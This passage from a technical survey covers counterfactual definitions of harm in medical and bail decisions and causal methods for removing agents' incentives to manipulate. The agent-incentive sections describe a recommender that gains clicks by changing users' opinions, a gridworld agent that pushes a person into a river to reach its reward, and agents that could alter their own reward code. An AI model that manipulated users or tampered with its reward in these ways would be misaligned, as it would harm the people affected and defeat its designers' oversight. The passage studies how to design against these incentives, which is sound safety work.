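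In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't try. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper does not shoot, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of his death and as harm. The definition can also classify a harmful act as harmless. If Alice steals from Bob's account and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount, Bob ends up with what he expected to have. H1 then fails, so the theft does not count as harm unless we set his default utility higher than what he started with.

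Each side has found real problems in the other's definition, and no single definition may fit every use of the word "harm". The definition by Richens and colleagues is more practical for many machine-learning problems. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, deciding whether an act was harmful can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and checking every alternative is impossible for continuous quantities such as drug doses. Beckers and colleagues expect that most models used to judge harm will be small enough for this not to matter.

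*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures a harm by how far the person's utility falls below the default utility or the utility of the best outcome an alternative would have caused, whichever is lower. For the two treatments, the paper compares all three options at once and takes being cured as the default. Every death on treatment 2 then counts as harm, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could, so treatment 2 harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2, who are 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

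They also object that if the default is no treatment, withholding treatment harms nobody, so minimising harm would mean choosing no treatment over treatment 2. This is a fair criticism of a policy that only minimises harm. But Richens and colleagues' agent weighs harm against utility, and would prefer treatment 2 to no treatment unless its harm aversion was above 3.

The new figures depend on assumed mechanisms as much as the old ones did. Calculating the 20% requires knowing that treatment 2 kills patients rather than just failing to cure them. Calculating the 16% requires assuming that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent. The trial results alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients dying on treatment 1 when they would have survived on treatment 2.

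## Whether experimental quantities are enough to avoid harm

A trial of the pill gives recovery rates, but not the number of patients whom the pill harms. One response is to define harm by the rates. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe a definition of this sort, which they call interventionist harm. A doctor does interventionist harm by giving a treatment when, for people with the patient's relevant features, the expected result is worse than the expected result of not giving it:

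E[U | do(treat), L=l] < E[U | do(don't treat), L=l].

Here U is the patient's utility, and L stands for the relevant features. A feature, such as age, is relevant if the doctor can measure it before treatment and if trials or other evidence show whether treatment helps or hurts people with that feature on average. *Counterfactual* harm, by contrast, occurs whenever this particular patient would have done better untreated.

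### Identical trials, different harms

In 2023, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl devised a case in which the two definitions can give different results. Dawid and Senn work through it in detail in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). In a trial of a drug, 49% of patients recover with it and 21% without it. The figures are the same for men and women, so giving the drug is not interventionist harm for either sex. Under the bounds given earlier, the drug could still be harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients.

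Records of patients who chose for themselves show a difference between the sexes.

| What happened | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and recovered | 19% | 49% |
| Took the drug and did not recover | 51% | 21% |
| Declined the drug and recovered | 21% | 21% |
| Declined the drug and did not recover | 9% | 9% |

The trial and the records together imply that the drug harms no women. If every woman took it, 49% would recover. Women who choose the drug and recover make up 19% of all women, so the other 30% must be women who decline it. Since only 30% of women decline it, all of them would recover on it. In the trial, 21% of women recovered without the drug, and in the records, women who declined it and recovered already make up 21% of all women. So none of the women who choose the drug would recover without it.

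The 49% of men who would recover if everyone took the drug are all men who choose it anyway. None of the men who decline it would recover on it, although 70% of them (21 out of 30) recover without it. The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

### The cost in lives

Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit, and has to decide about a man without knowing what he would have chosen. The score for treating him is 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor withholds the drug. If every doctor did this, 21% of men would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. Their general argument is short. Giving each patient the option with the higher recovery rate, in light of what is known about the patient, maximises the number of recoveries. A rule that ever chooses differently on the same information therefore reduces it. Sarvet and Stensrud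 put the same point in terms of mortality: when the outcome is death and policy-makers optimise counterfactual utilities, in general more people will die. (If harm and benefit have equal weight, the two approaches agree.)

People who put extra weight on harm can accept the arithmetic, because they don't think the number of survivors is all that matters. Still, the example shows how many recoveries that extra weight can prevent. With a weight of 3, 49 men in every hundred miss a cure so that the drug does not deprive 21 others of a recovery.

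Sarvet and Stensrud also object that, except in extreme cases, nobody ever learns a patient's response type, even after treatment. Someone overseeing an automated system therefore cannot tell from its patients' outcomes how well its policy met a counterfactual standard, whereas checking an interventionist standard only requires counting outcomes in a suitable comparison. Sarvet and Stensrud doubt, too, that "first, do no harm" has the counterfactual meaning in medicine. When outcomes are uncertain, the test in medical ethics is whether the doctor met a standard of due care, and a new treatment can meet that standard if it does no worse than the old one in trials. By that test, prescribing the pill could be acceptable even in model B.

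Mueller and Pearl's defence, as Dawid and Senn summarise it, is that doctors should ideally treat just the patients who would recover only with treatment. Treating patients for whom it makes no difference is wasteful, and treating those who would recover only without it is harmful. Since doctors cannot identify these groups in advance, they should judge a policy by the probabilities of benefit and harm. The case of the two sexes is meant to show that averages do not reveal these probabilities. In a 2025 commentary, Mueller and Pearl also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they called indispensable even for analysing real quantities.

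Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records. Anyone who combines the records with the trial can also work out average effects separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would not. The drug raises the recovery rate by 70 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 70 in the second, which is interventionist harm to men who would decline it. They prove that, if the trial and the records describe the same population, the data establish that a treatment counterfactually harms someone exactly when they establish that it does worse on average either for people who would choose it or for people who would decline it.

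This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning could have detected the problem, but it does not show that averages detect all harm. In the original pill example, patients choose at random, so neither analysis detects any harm, even if model B is right and the pill kills half of them. The two sides would also still disagree about a man whose inclination is unknown, since Dawid and Senn would treat him and a doctor who gave harm a weight of 3 would not. If the doctor can ask him, the dispute disappears. If only men who want the drug get it, 70% recover, which is more than under either policy.

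The exact figures also depend on unusually tidy data. Dawid and Senn find that with the same trial and slightly different records, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. They doubt that trials and records ever describe the same population closely enough. In one arthritis study, two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols enrolled noticeably different patients, and even patients on the same drug had different outcomes. Dawid and Senn think that whether a treatment helps on average carries over to new patients more reliably than the exact recovery rates do. This favours the interventionist approach, which needs only the direction of the effect to decide whether to treat a patient.

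### Which counterfactual losses an experiment can evaluate

Some objectives depend on what would have happened under other actions but can still be evaluated with experimental data alone. Benedikt Koch and Kosuke Imai work out exactly which ones in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. A loss is a penalty that the agent tries to keep low. An ordinary loss depends on the action and its actual outcome, while a counterfactual loss may also depend on the outcomes that the other actions would have had. The risk of a policy is its average loss.

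Suppose that the data come from a randomised trial, or from decisions that were as good as random given the recorded features. With K possible actions, numbered from 0 to K − 1, the data determine the difference in risk between any two policies if and only if the loss for choosing d has the form

ℓ(d; y₀, …, y_K₋₁) = ω₀(d, y₀) + … + ω_K₋₁(d, y_K₋₁) + c(y₀, …, y_K₋₁).

Each ω term uses one potential outcome. The last term can combine several, but it does not depend on the action, so it cancels when we compare policies. We can determine the risk itself, and not just differences in risk, only if the loss can be written without that last term. Koch and Imai call losses of this form additive.

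Additive losses work because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each of those averages requires the outcome distribution of only one action. The pill example shows why other losses fail. With two actions and two outcomes, the condition reduces to requiring that the loss favour or disfavour taking the pill by the same amount in models A and B. The harm-penalised utility U − λh fails this test whenever λ is above 0, because the penalty for taking the pill is 0 in model A and λ/2 in model B.

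With two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss. For example, a doctor who wants a penalty for treating patients who would have recovered anyway can instead use an equal reward for every patient who recovers untreated. The two schemes favour the same policies because they differ by a fixed amount for each patient, whatever she does. With three or more actions, this substitution can fail, because the penalty for not choosing one action may depend on which of the others the agent chose.

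### Harm to an arrestee and harm to the public

Koch and Imai illustrate this with a judge who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision, or detain him until trial. The outcome is good if he commits no crime before the trial, and they assume that detention guarantees a good outcome. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. The judge also wants to avoid two kinds of harm.

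- *Harm to the arrestee* is unnecessary severity, such as detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released.
- *Harm to the public* is a crime that follows from the judge's choice between release and supervision. Either release leads to a crime that supervision would have prevented, or supervision leads to one that would not have happened after release.

A penalty for harm to the arrestee fits the additive form. The burden of detention is known, so the penalty depends only on whether a milder option would have worked, which involves one potential outcome at a time. An ordinary loss generally cannot reproduce this penalty, because the loss from detention depends separately on how release and supervision would have turned out. A penalty for harm to the public does not fit the additive form, because it depends jointly on how the same person would behave under release and under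 supervision.

In their numerical example, 20% of arrestees would never offend, 25% would offend only if released without supervision, 20% would offend only if supervised, and 35% would offend unless detained. A trial would show that 40% do not offend when released and 45% do not offend when supervised. It would show the same figures if 40% would never offend, 5% would offend only if released without supervision, nobody would offend only if supervised, and 55% would offend unless detained. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for harm to the public, 0.04 for unnecessary supervision, and, for unnecessary detention, 0.4 for each milder option that would have worked. The average losses are then as follows.

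| What the loss counts | Release | Supervise | Detain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and cost only, either population | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.300 | Detain |
| Also harm to the arrestee, either population | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervise |
| Also harm to the public, first population | 0.725 | 0.696 | 0.640 | Detain |
| Also harm to the public, second population | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervise |

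A judge with trial data can therefore take unnecessary detention into account, and doing so changes the decision. But if the judge also penalises harm to the public, the best choice depends on which population is the real one, which cannot be determined from the trial data.

The difficulty disappears under monotonicity, the assumption that nobody does worse under a stricter option. Koch and Imai prove that if monotonicity holds and the outcome has two values, every counterfactual loss can be written in additive form. Each arrestee is then fully described by the mildest option that would keep him out of trouble. Subtraction gives the shares, which are those of the second population: 40% for release, 45 − 40 = 5% for supervision, and 55% for detention. But the judge has to assume that supervision never leads anyone to offend.

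### Russian roulette

Giving extra weight to harm can lead to strange choices even when all the probabilities are known. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes someone who must spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at himself. The gun has six chambers, one of them loaded, but he may switch to a gun with one loaded chamber out of seven. He obviously should, because switching raises his chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7.

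The two spins are independent, which gives four cases:

- He survives with either gun: 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42.
- He dies with either gun: 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42.
- He survives only with the six-chamber gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.
- He survives only with the seven-chamber gun: 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42.

Now let a death caused by switching count twice as much as a life saved by it. With a life saved worth 0.5 and a death caused worth −1, the expected value of switching is

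0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

By this rule, he should keep the more dangerous gun. An agent that maximises U − λh, with the six-chamber gun as the default, would make the same mistake for any harm aversion λ above 0.2.

Gelman and Mikhaeil compare this with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works on everyone except the one-sixth of people with a certain genetic condition. A new one fails only for the one-seventh of people with a different, unrelated condition. Everyone must get the same antidote. The probabilities are the same as before, but switching would now kill a definite group of people whom the current antidote would save. Refusing to switch is at least understandable here, as it is in some versions of the trolley problem.

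Their solution is to treat luck differently from differences between people. In the roulette case, we first average over the spin, which gives the player a survival probability of 5/6 without switching and 6/7 with it. Only then do we apply the unequal weights. Switching never lowers anyone's survival probability, so it has a positive value of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. In the snakebite case, each patient's outcome under each antidote is already fixed, so the original calculation still applies. Many cases involve both luck and differences between people. For example, some headaches may be migraines that a drug cannot help, while others respond to it with some probability.

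Whether outcomes are fixed may not be what matters. Gelman and Mikhaeil also imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can arrange instead to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, but nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups, so it could make sense to treat this as luck too. Adopting Beckers's account of chance would not fix the rule either. He also treats the outcomes with the two guns as independent, which is how the −1/21 arose. The result depends on the order of averaging and weighting.

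An agent that followed this advice would need to know why outcomes vary. A trial of the two guns and a trial of the two antidotes would give the same survival rates, so the agent would have to learn elsewhere that the outcomes depend on spinning cylinders for the guns and on genes for the antidotes.

### Cycles and coherence

Gelman and Mikhaeil see the roulette result as a sign of incoherence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice sets conditions on preferences between gambles. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Utilities that depend on what did not happen can violate these conditions. This creates the risk of a "money pump", in which someone pays for a series of exchanges that each look like an improvement, but ends up with what they had at the start.

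In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud construct a cycle from three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes, with rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent TB (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant TB (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
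| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant TB (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many people as it harms. Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, so doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones, so doctors switch again. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. Two changes that each met the doctors' standard have led to a treatment that is worse, by that standard, than no treatment. Expected utility avoids this because it gives each option a single score. The ranking then depends on the utilities chosen, and Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable utilities can produce any order of the three options.

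The cycle arises because the rule counts how many people gain or lose but ignores how much, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues measures the size of each harm, and an agent using it would avoid this cycle. The agent switches only if the gain in average utility exceeds λ times the expected harm, so every switch raises average utility and no series of switches can return to the start. In the tuberculosis example, with the ranks as utilities, no switch raises the average, so the agent would stay with whichever option was the default.

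Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reject the charge of incoherence. They argue that the critics are wrong to define preferences over distributions of *realised* outcomes, such as "half cured, half with resistant TB", because someone who cares about harm has preferences over *potential* outcomes, which include what would have happened under the other options. Applied to potential outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that maximising expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the conditions, including transitivity. The cycle disappears because "no treatment, when the alternative was strong antibiotics" and "no treatment, when the alternative was weak antibiotics" are now different items.

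The reply is mathematically correct and shows that caring about unchosen outcomes is not a logical mistake, but it offers less protection in practice. Doctors who made the two switches in the tuberculosis example would still end up with weak antibiotics, however we describe their preferences. Koch and colleagues point out that the natural way to choose among three treatments is to compare all three at once, which always gives a transitive ranking. That is good advice for designing an agent, though the ranking of two options may then depend on which other options are being compared.

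They also defend the roulette example by applying its numbers to bail decisions. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would not be rearrested if released, and 6/7 would not be if required to pay cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes it for about 12%. A judge could reasonably refuse to impose bail, because coercion by the state needs a strong justification. That judgment is plausible, but it does little to support counterfactual utilities. An ordinary utility that treated imposing bail as more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest would give the same answer, as Koch and colleagues in effect acknowledge when they discuss costs. The bail example also doesn't make keeping the six-chamber gun more sensible.

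Their criticism of Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is stronger. The unequal weights were defined for outcomes of 0 or 1, so applying them to probabilities requires extending the formula. Two formulas that agree at 0 and 1 can differ in between, so that one recommends the seven-chamber gun and the other the six-chamber gun. The solution can also violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, even when the preferences are over potential outcomes. With two actions, under mild conditions, it makes the same recommendations as some rule without unequal weights. That seems right in the roulette case, since the player has reason to care only about his chance of survival.

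People seem to care about unchosen outcomes. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility for money can produce both choices, but Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can. These choices don't settle whether an agent acting for people should choose the same way. Koch and colleagues leave that to decision-makers and see the statistician's job as finding the best decision for a given utility.

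### Deciding with bounds

An agent that gives harm extra weight and has only trial data will often face a range of possible scores for an action. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the decision is clear. In the tuberculosis example, let w be the weight of a harm relative to a benefit. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics is acceptable at w = 1 and unacceptable at any w above 2. Between these values, the bounds do not determine whether the switch is acceptable.

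Sarvet and Stensrud report that Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang propose to resolve such cases by minimising the worst-case regret. Regret is how far a decision falls short of the best one available. For each option, the agent finds the largest regret consistent with the data, then picks the option for which this is smallest.

Take the drug with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and suppose there are no records of what patients choose. If h is the share harmed, the share helped is 0.28 + h. With a weight of 3, the score for treating is

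(0.28 + h) − 3h = 0.28 − 2h,

where h can be anything from 0 to 0.21. The score therefore lies between −0.14 and 0.28. Treating could be a mistake that costs 0.14, and withholding the drug could be a mistake that costs 0.28, so the agent treats. A more cautious agent that maximised the worst-case score would withhold the drug, because treating could score −0.14 and withholding scores 0. The two agents have the same data and the same values, and they still disagree. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a larger trial would not generally bring such rules together, so whoever chooses the rule has an extra degree of freedom that an interventionist does not have.

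When an agent must choose between two options, minimising worst-case regret amounts to assuming that h is in the middle of its range. Here that means assuming the drug harms 10.5% of patients, though the data don't make this more likely than 0% or 21%.

The rule guarantees that the agent's score will be within 0.14 of the best option's score, whatever the true value of h, but not that the agent makes the right choice or that harm stays below any particular level. The agent treats the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, for instance, even though the drug harms 21% of them. Capping the upper bound, as described in the previous section, would limit the harm, but any cap below 21% would also deny the drug to the women, whom it never harms. Koch and colleagues add that rules based on bounds can be very conservative or fail to give a recommendation, and that these problems often get worse with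 more treatments.

The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes like the one with the guns. Suppose an agent knows only the survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7 and gives harm a weight of 2. Switching could harm anywhere from 0 to 1/7 of people, so the score for switching lies between −5/42 and 1/42. The agent keeps the six-chamber gun because that minimises its worst-case regret.

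## Incentives that run through some causal paths and not others

A recommender system that is rewarded for each click can get clicks by learning what its users like or by changing what they like. Its designers may welcome the first and want to prevent the second, even if both produce the same number of clicks and nobody can say which tastes users ought to have. This requirement is about the causal path from the agent's action to its reward. Stating it exactly requires counterfactuals, but designers can often meet it with much less causal knowledge than the definition suggests.

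### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Some nodes are decisions, which the agent makes, and some are utilities, whose total the agent maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. If we attach an equation and an independent noise term to every node except the decision, we get a structural causal model with one equation missing, which the agent's policy fills in.

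In their recommender example, the choice of posts affects clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

Let a* be the agent's optimal action, and let R(a*, X(a)) be the reward from a* if the variable X took the value that it would have had under another action a. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

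E[R(a*, X(a))] ≠ E[R(a*)] for some a.

Suppose 60% of users click on an inflammatory post, but only 40% would click on it if they held the opinions they would have had after seeing a neutral post. The two sides are then 0.4 and 0.6, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions.

R(a*, X(a)) is a nested counterfactual, because it has one potential outcome inside another. It combines two actions in a single case, so it is on rung three. An earlier version of the framework, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), stayed on rung two. It used probability tables instead of equations and tested whether an agent would gain from being able to set X directly. Unlike the nested definition, this test also picks out variables that the agent cannot influence. For example, a recommender would get more clicks if it could choose its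 users' initial opinions, but no post can change those.

### Ruling out an incentive from the graph

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a chain there can be no incentive, because either the action cannot affect X, so X(a) is the same as X(a*), or X cannot affect the reward, so changing it makes no difference. In both cases R(a*, X(a)) equals R(a*) for every individual, whatever the equations and the noise. A designer can therefore establish from the diagram that these two quantities are equal without knowing either, even though one is counterfactual.

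A chain means only that some equations compatible with the diagram would create an incentive, so the actual equations may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

To rule out an incentive, a designer only has to know which arrows are missing. Experiments cannot fully establish this, because a trial can find no effect even when there is an arrow, as in model B of the pill. Designers more often know that an arrow is missing because they built the system that way. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original preferences. Posts still affect predicted clicks, so the system still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

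The prediction has to be about the original user. If the training data came from people who had already read a series of other posts, the reward would reflect the effects of those posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually. The diagram also has to be complete, because if the recommender could alter the stored model, it would have an incentive to do that instead.

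### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method that gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Examples include a person's political beliefs, a market price that it would be illegal to manipulate, and the code that calculates the agent's own reward.

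Write Z for the delicate variable and ā for a default action. The full effect of action a on the reward, compared with the default, is

R(a, Z(a)) − R(ā, Z(ā)).

To remove the part that passes through Z, we keep Z at the value it would have had under the default:

R(a, Z(ā)) − R(ā, Z(ā)).

The second term does not depend on a, so the agent maximises E[R(a, Z(ā))], which Farquhar and colleagues call a *path-specific objective*. The agent cannot change Z(ā), so it has no incentive to control Z. They describe such an agent as not intending to affect the delicate state, in the sense of intention discussed under blame.

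In the main example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1, episode ends | 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | 10, episode ends |
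| Barge | person falls in the river, 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person out of the way, takes the short route and gets a reward of 10. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption pushing doesn't open the short route, so the agent takes the long route and gets 1. It gets less reward because the reward function leaves out something that matters. If the reward function included a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent's plan would score −1 and the path-specific agent's plan would still score 1. The designers could add that penalty in a case this simple, but path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

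The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that takes a random action 10% of the time. If it happens to knock the person into the river, it then takes the short way, and its average reward rises to 1.43. But it would have no reason to pull the person out, because the objective gives no credit for improving a delicate state either.

The choice of default matters here too. If the designers had made barging the default, the agent would evaluate its plans as if the path were clear, take the short way, and get stuck behind the person.

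### Why experiments fail after the first step

Nothing in the barging example is random, so experiments reveal every counterfactual. To see what happens with noise, we first rewrite the nested quantity. Correa and colleagues prove a general rule for this, which here gives

P(R(a, Z(ā))=r) = Σ_z P(R(a, z)=r, Z(ā)=z).

The right-hand side is a joint probability of two things that happen under different actions. If Z and the reward have independent noise, and the action affects no other variable that influences both, the joint probability splits into a product:

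Σ_z P(R(a, z)=r) · P(Z(ā)=z).

An ideal experiment can estimate each factor. The first requires taking action a while setting Z to z, and the second requires taking the default and observing Z.

Even this step assumes that R(a, z) and Z(ā) are independent, which no experiment can check. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, explain that this independence follows if all the noise terms are independent, as Pearl's models often assume. It does not follow in a rival framework by the epidemiologist James Robins, which restricts only variables that could occur together under a single intervention. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that an experimenter could enforce the independence by randomising Z, but would then no longer see how the action affects Z.

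With more than one time step, the noise terms can all be independent and experiments still fail. Suppose the action affects an ordinary variable S, and S then affects both the reward and the delicate variable Z. The objective gives the agent credit for the effect of S on the reward, but not for its effect through Z. It therefore needs S as it is under a for one purpose and S as it would have been under ā for the other:

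E[R(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_{s,s′,z} E[R(a, s, z)] · P(Z(s′)=z) · P(S(a)=s, S(ā)=s′).

The last factor is the joint distribution of one variable under two actions. This is the same kind of quantity as the share of patients whom the pill harms, so no experiment can sample it.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, turned this into a condition on the graph. Take the effect of X on Y along some chosen set of paths. Experiments cannot identify it if there is another variable W with

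- a chosen path from X to W,
- a chosen path from W to Y, and
- an excluded path from W to Y.

If all the noise terms are independent and no such variable exists, experiments can identify the effect. Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness", because it behaves as if X had one value along one path and another value along the other. In our case the witness is S. Almost any task with several steps has one, since most of what an agent changes now will affect both its later rewards and the delicate state. (Some special models escape the result, including linear ones.)

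An invented example shows how this can affect a decision. A news service opens with either a sports story (the default) or a political story. Half of its users subscribe whichever story it opens with. Subscribing shifts a user's tastes towards the service's topics, and the service earns 1 from each subscriber whose tastes have shifted. If it opens with the political story, a sponsor also pays it 0.1 per user. Tastes are the delicate variable, and subscribing is the witness.

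The sports story has a path-specific score of 0.5. The political story's score is 0.1 plus the share of users who subscribe after seeing it and whose tastes would also have shifted after the sports story. If the same people would subscribe after either story, the political story scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the service should open with politics. If the political story attracts exactly the people whom the sports story would have put off, it scores 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the service should open with sports. A trial of the two stories would give the same results in either scenario.

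### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

In a simulator, the designers can replay each case under the default with the same noise. Elsewhere they need a stand-in for Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- a fixed state, such as the value that Z has now;
- a forecast state, drawn from an assumed rule for how Z changes over time;
- a default policy, where Z comes from the distribution that a trusted policy would produce.

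The first two are interventional, because they set Z to a constant or to a random value that is unrelated to how this particular user would have responded. The third depends on how we use the noise. If we replay the same user under the default policy, we get the nested counterfactual. If we draw a new value Z* from the default distribution, independently of the user's noise, the objective becomes

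E[R(a, Z*)] = Σ_z P(Z(ā)=z) · E[R(a, z)],

and every term involves only one course of action. The independence that we had to assume earlier now holds by construction, because a random number generator supplies Z*. This works even with a recanting witness. In principle, an experimenter could estimate the whole expression by observing Z in one group under the default, then taking action a in a second group while setting Z at random to match. Nobody can or should assign people's political beliefs this way, so in practice the designers would need a model of how beliefs affect the reward, but it would not have to be a model of counterfactuals.

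The news service's scores under each method are as follows.

| How the evaluation fills in tastes | Rung | Sports | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes (ordinary reward) | two | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at their current, unshifted value | two | 0 | 0.10 |
| Forecast that 30% of users' tastes shift | two | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Default policy, new noise | two | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Default policy, same noise, if the same users subscribe | three | 0.50 | 0.60 |
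| Default policy, same noise, if different users subscribe | three | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The rung-two methods always rank politics highest, so in the last case they select a different story from the one the exact objective selects. But every method in the table except the ordinary reward removes the incentive to change tastes, because the values it fills in do not depend on the agent's action. An agent with a poor estimate of Z(ā) may misjudge which action earns the most by legitimate means, but it still gains nothing by manipulating anyone. Rung-three knowledge therefore makes the objective more accurate but does not make the agent less manipulative.

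### Two substitutes from epidemiology

Epidemiologists had already encountered this problem in mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They have developed two substitutes for the nested quantity, both of which estimate something different from the original.

*Randomised interventional effects* replace each person's own intermediate value with a random draw from the distribution under one treatment or the other, as in the last formula. Miles shows that this changes the meaning of an indirect effect. He proposes that a measure of indirect effects should be zero whenever the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the intermediate variable, and proves that randomised interventional effects can be nonzero even then.

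His application concerns HIV drugs, where the intermediate variable is how regularly patients take their pills. Suppose that on a new regimen half of patients start missing pills, but their treatment works anyway. The other half take their pills regularly on either regimen, but their treatment would fail if they missed any. No patient's treatment fails because the regimen made them miss pills. Now assign pill-taking at random, using the new regimen's distribution. Half of the patients in the vulnerable group miss pills, so treatment fails for a quarter of all patients. Under the old regimen's distribution nobody misses pills and no treatment fails. The randomised indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, though no individual has an indirect effect at all. (Making the draws separately within each group would fix this, if doctors could tell the groups apart.)

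The randomised effects also need not add up to the treatment's ordinary total effect. Similarly, the news service's sports story earns 0.5 per user but scores only 0.25 when tastes are drawn at random, because the draw breaks the link between subscribing and having shifted tastes.

*Separable effects* instead divide the treatment into one part that affects the outcome only through the intermediate variable and another that affects it only by other routes. The indirect effect is then the change in outcome when patients get a modified treatment that lacks the first part. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show that this makes questions about mediation testable in future randomised trials, without nested counterfactuals. They also prove that separable effects and the nested-counterfactual approach remain closely linked unless there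 is a recanting witness, such as another variable that the treatment affects and that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) reports that separable effects no longer isolate what passes through the intermediate variable when such a variable exists.

For a recommender, a separable effect would be the result of a redesign. Suppose the wording of headlines influences users' opinions, while the ranking of stories influences only whether users find what they were looking for. The company could run a trial that combines a new ranking system with the old headlines, which would test a product it could sell. But if the ranking also shaped opinions, the trial would not isolate the effect the designers cared about. Nabi and Benkeser observe that the method is most credible for engineered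 treatments, such as vaccines with distinct components. This suggests that it may suit software better than most drugs.

Their paper finds conditions under which the nested quantity itself can be measured. These conditions require a marker, present before treatment, that fully determines what the intermediate variable would be under the reference treatment. For example, a source of faecal contamination upstream might determine exactly which households would have contaminated tap water without chlorination. A researcher who can observe the source then knows whether a household's water would have been contaminated without chlorination, even if it was chlorinated. They do not claim that such markers are common, and it is hard to imagine one for a person's future political opinions.

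### Training without the counterfactual

Several training methods remove an incentive without estimating what would have happened otherwise. The simplest is to freeze something, as with the stored model of users' preferences. Another is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function, so that it gains nothing by altering the reward code. Farquhar and colleagues classify both methods as path-specific objectives with a fixed state.

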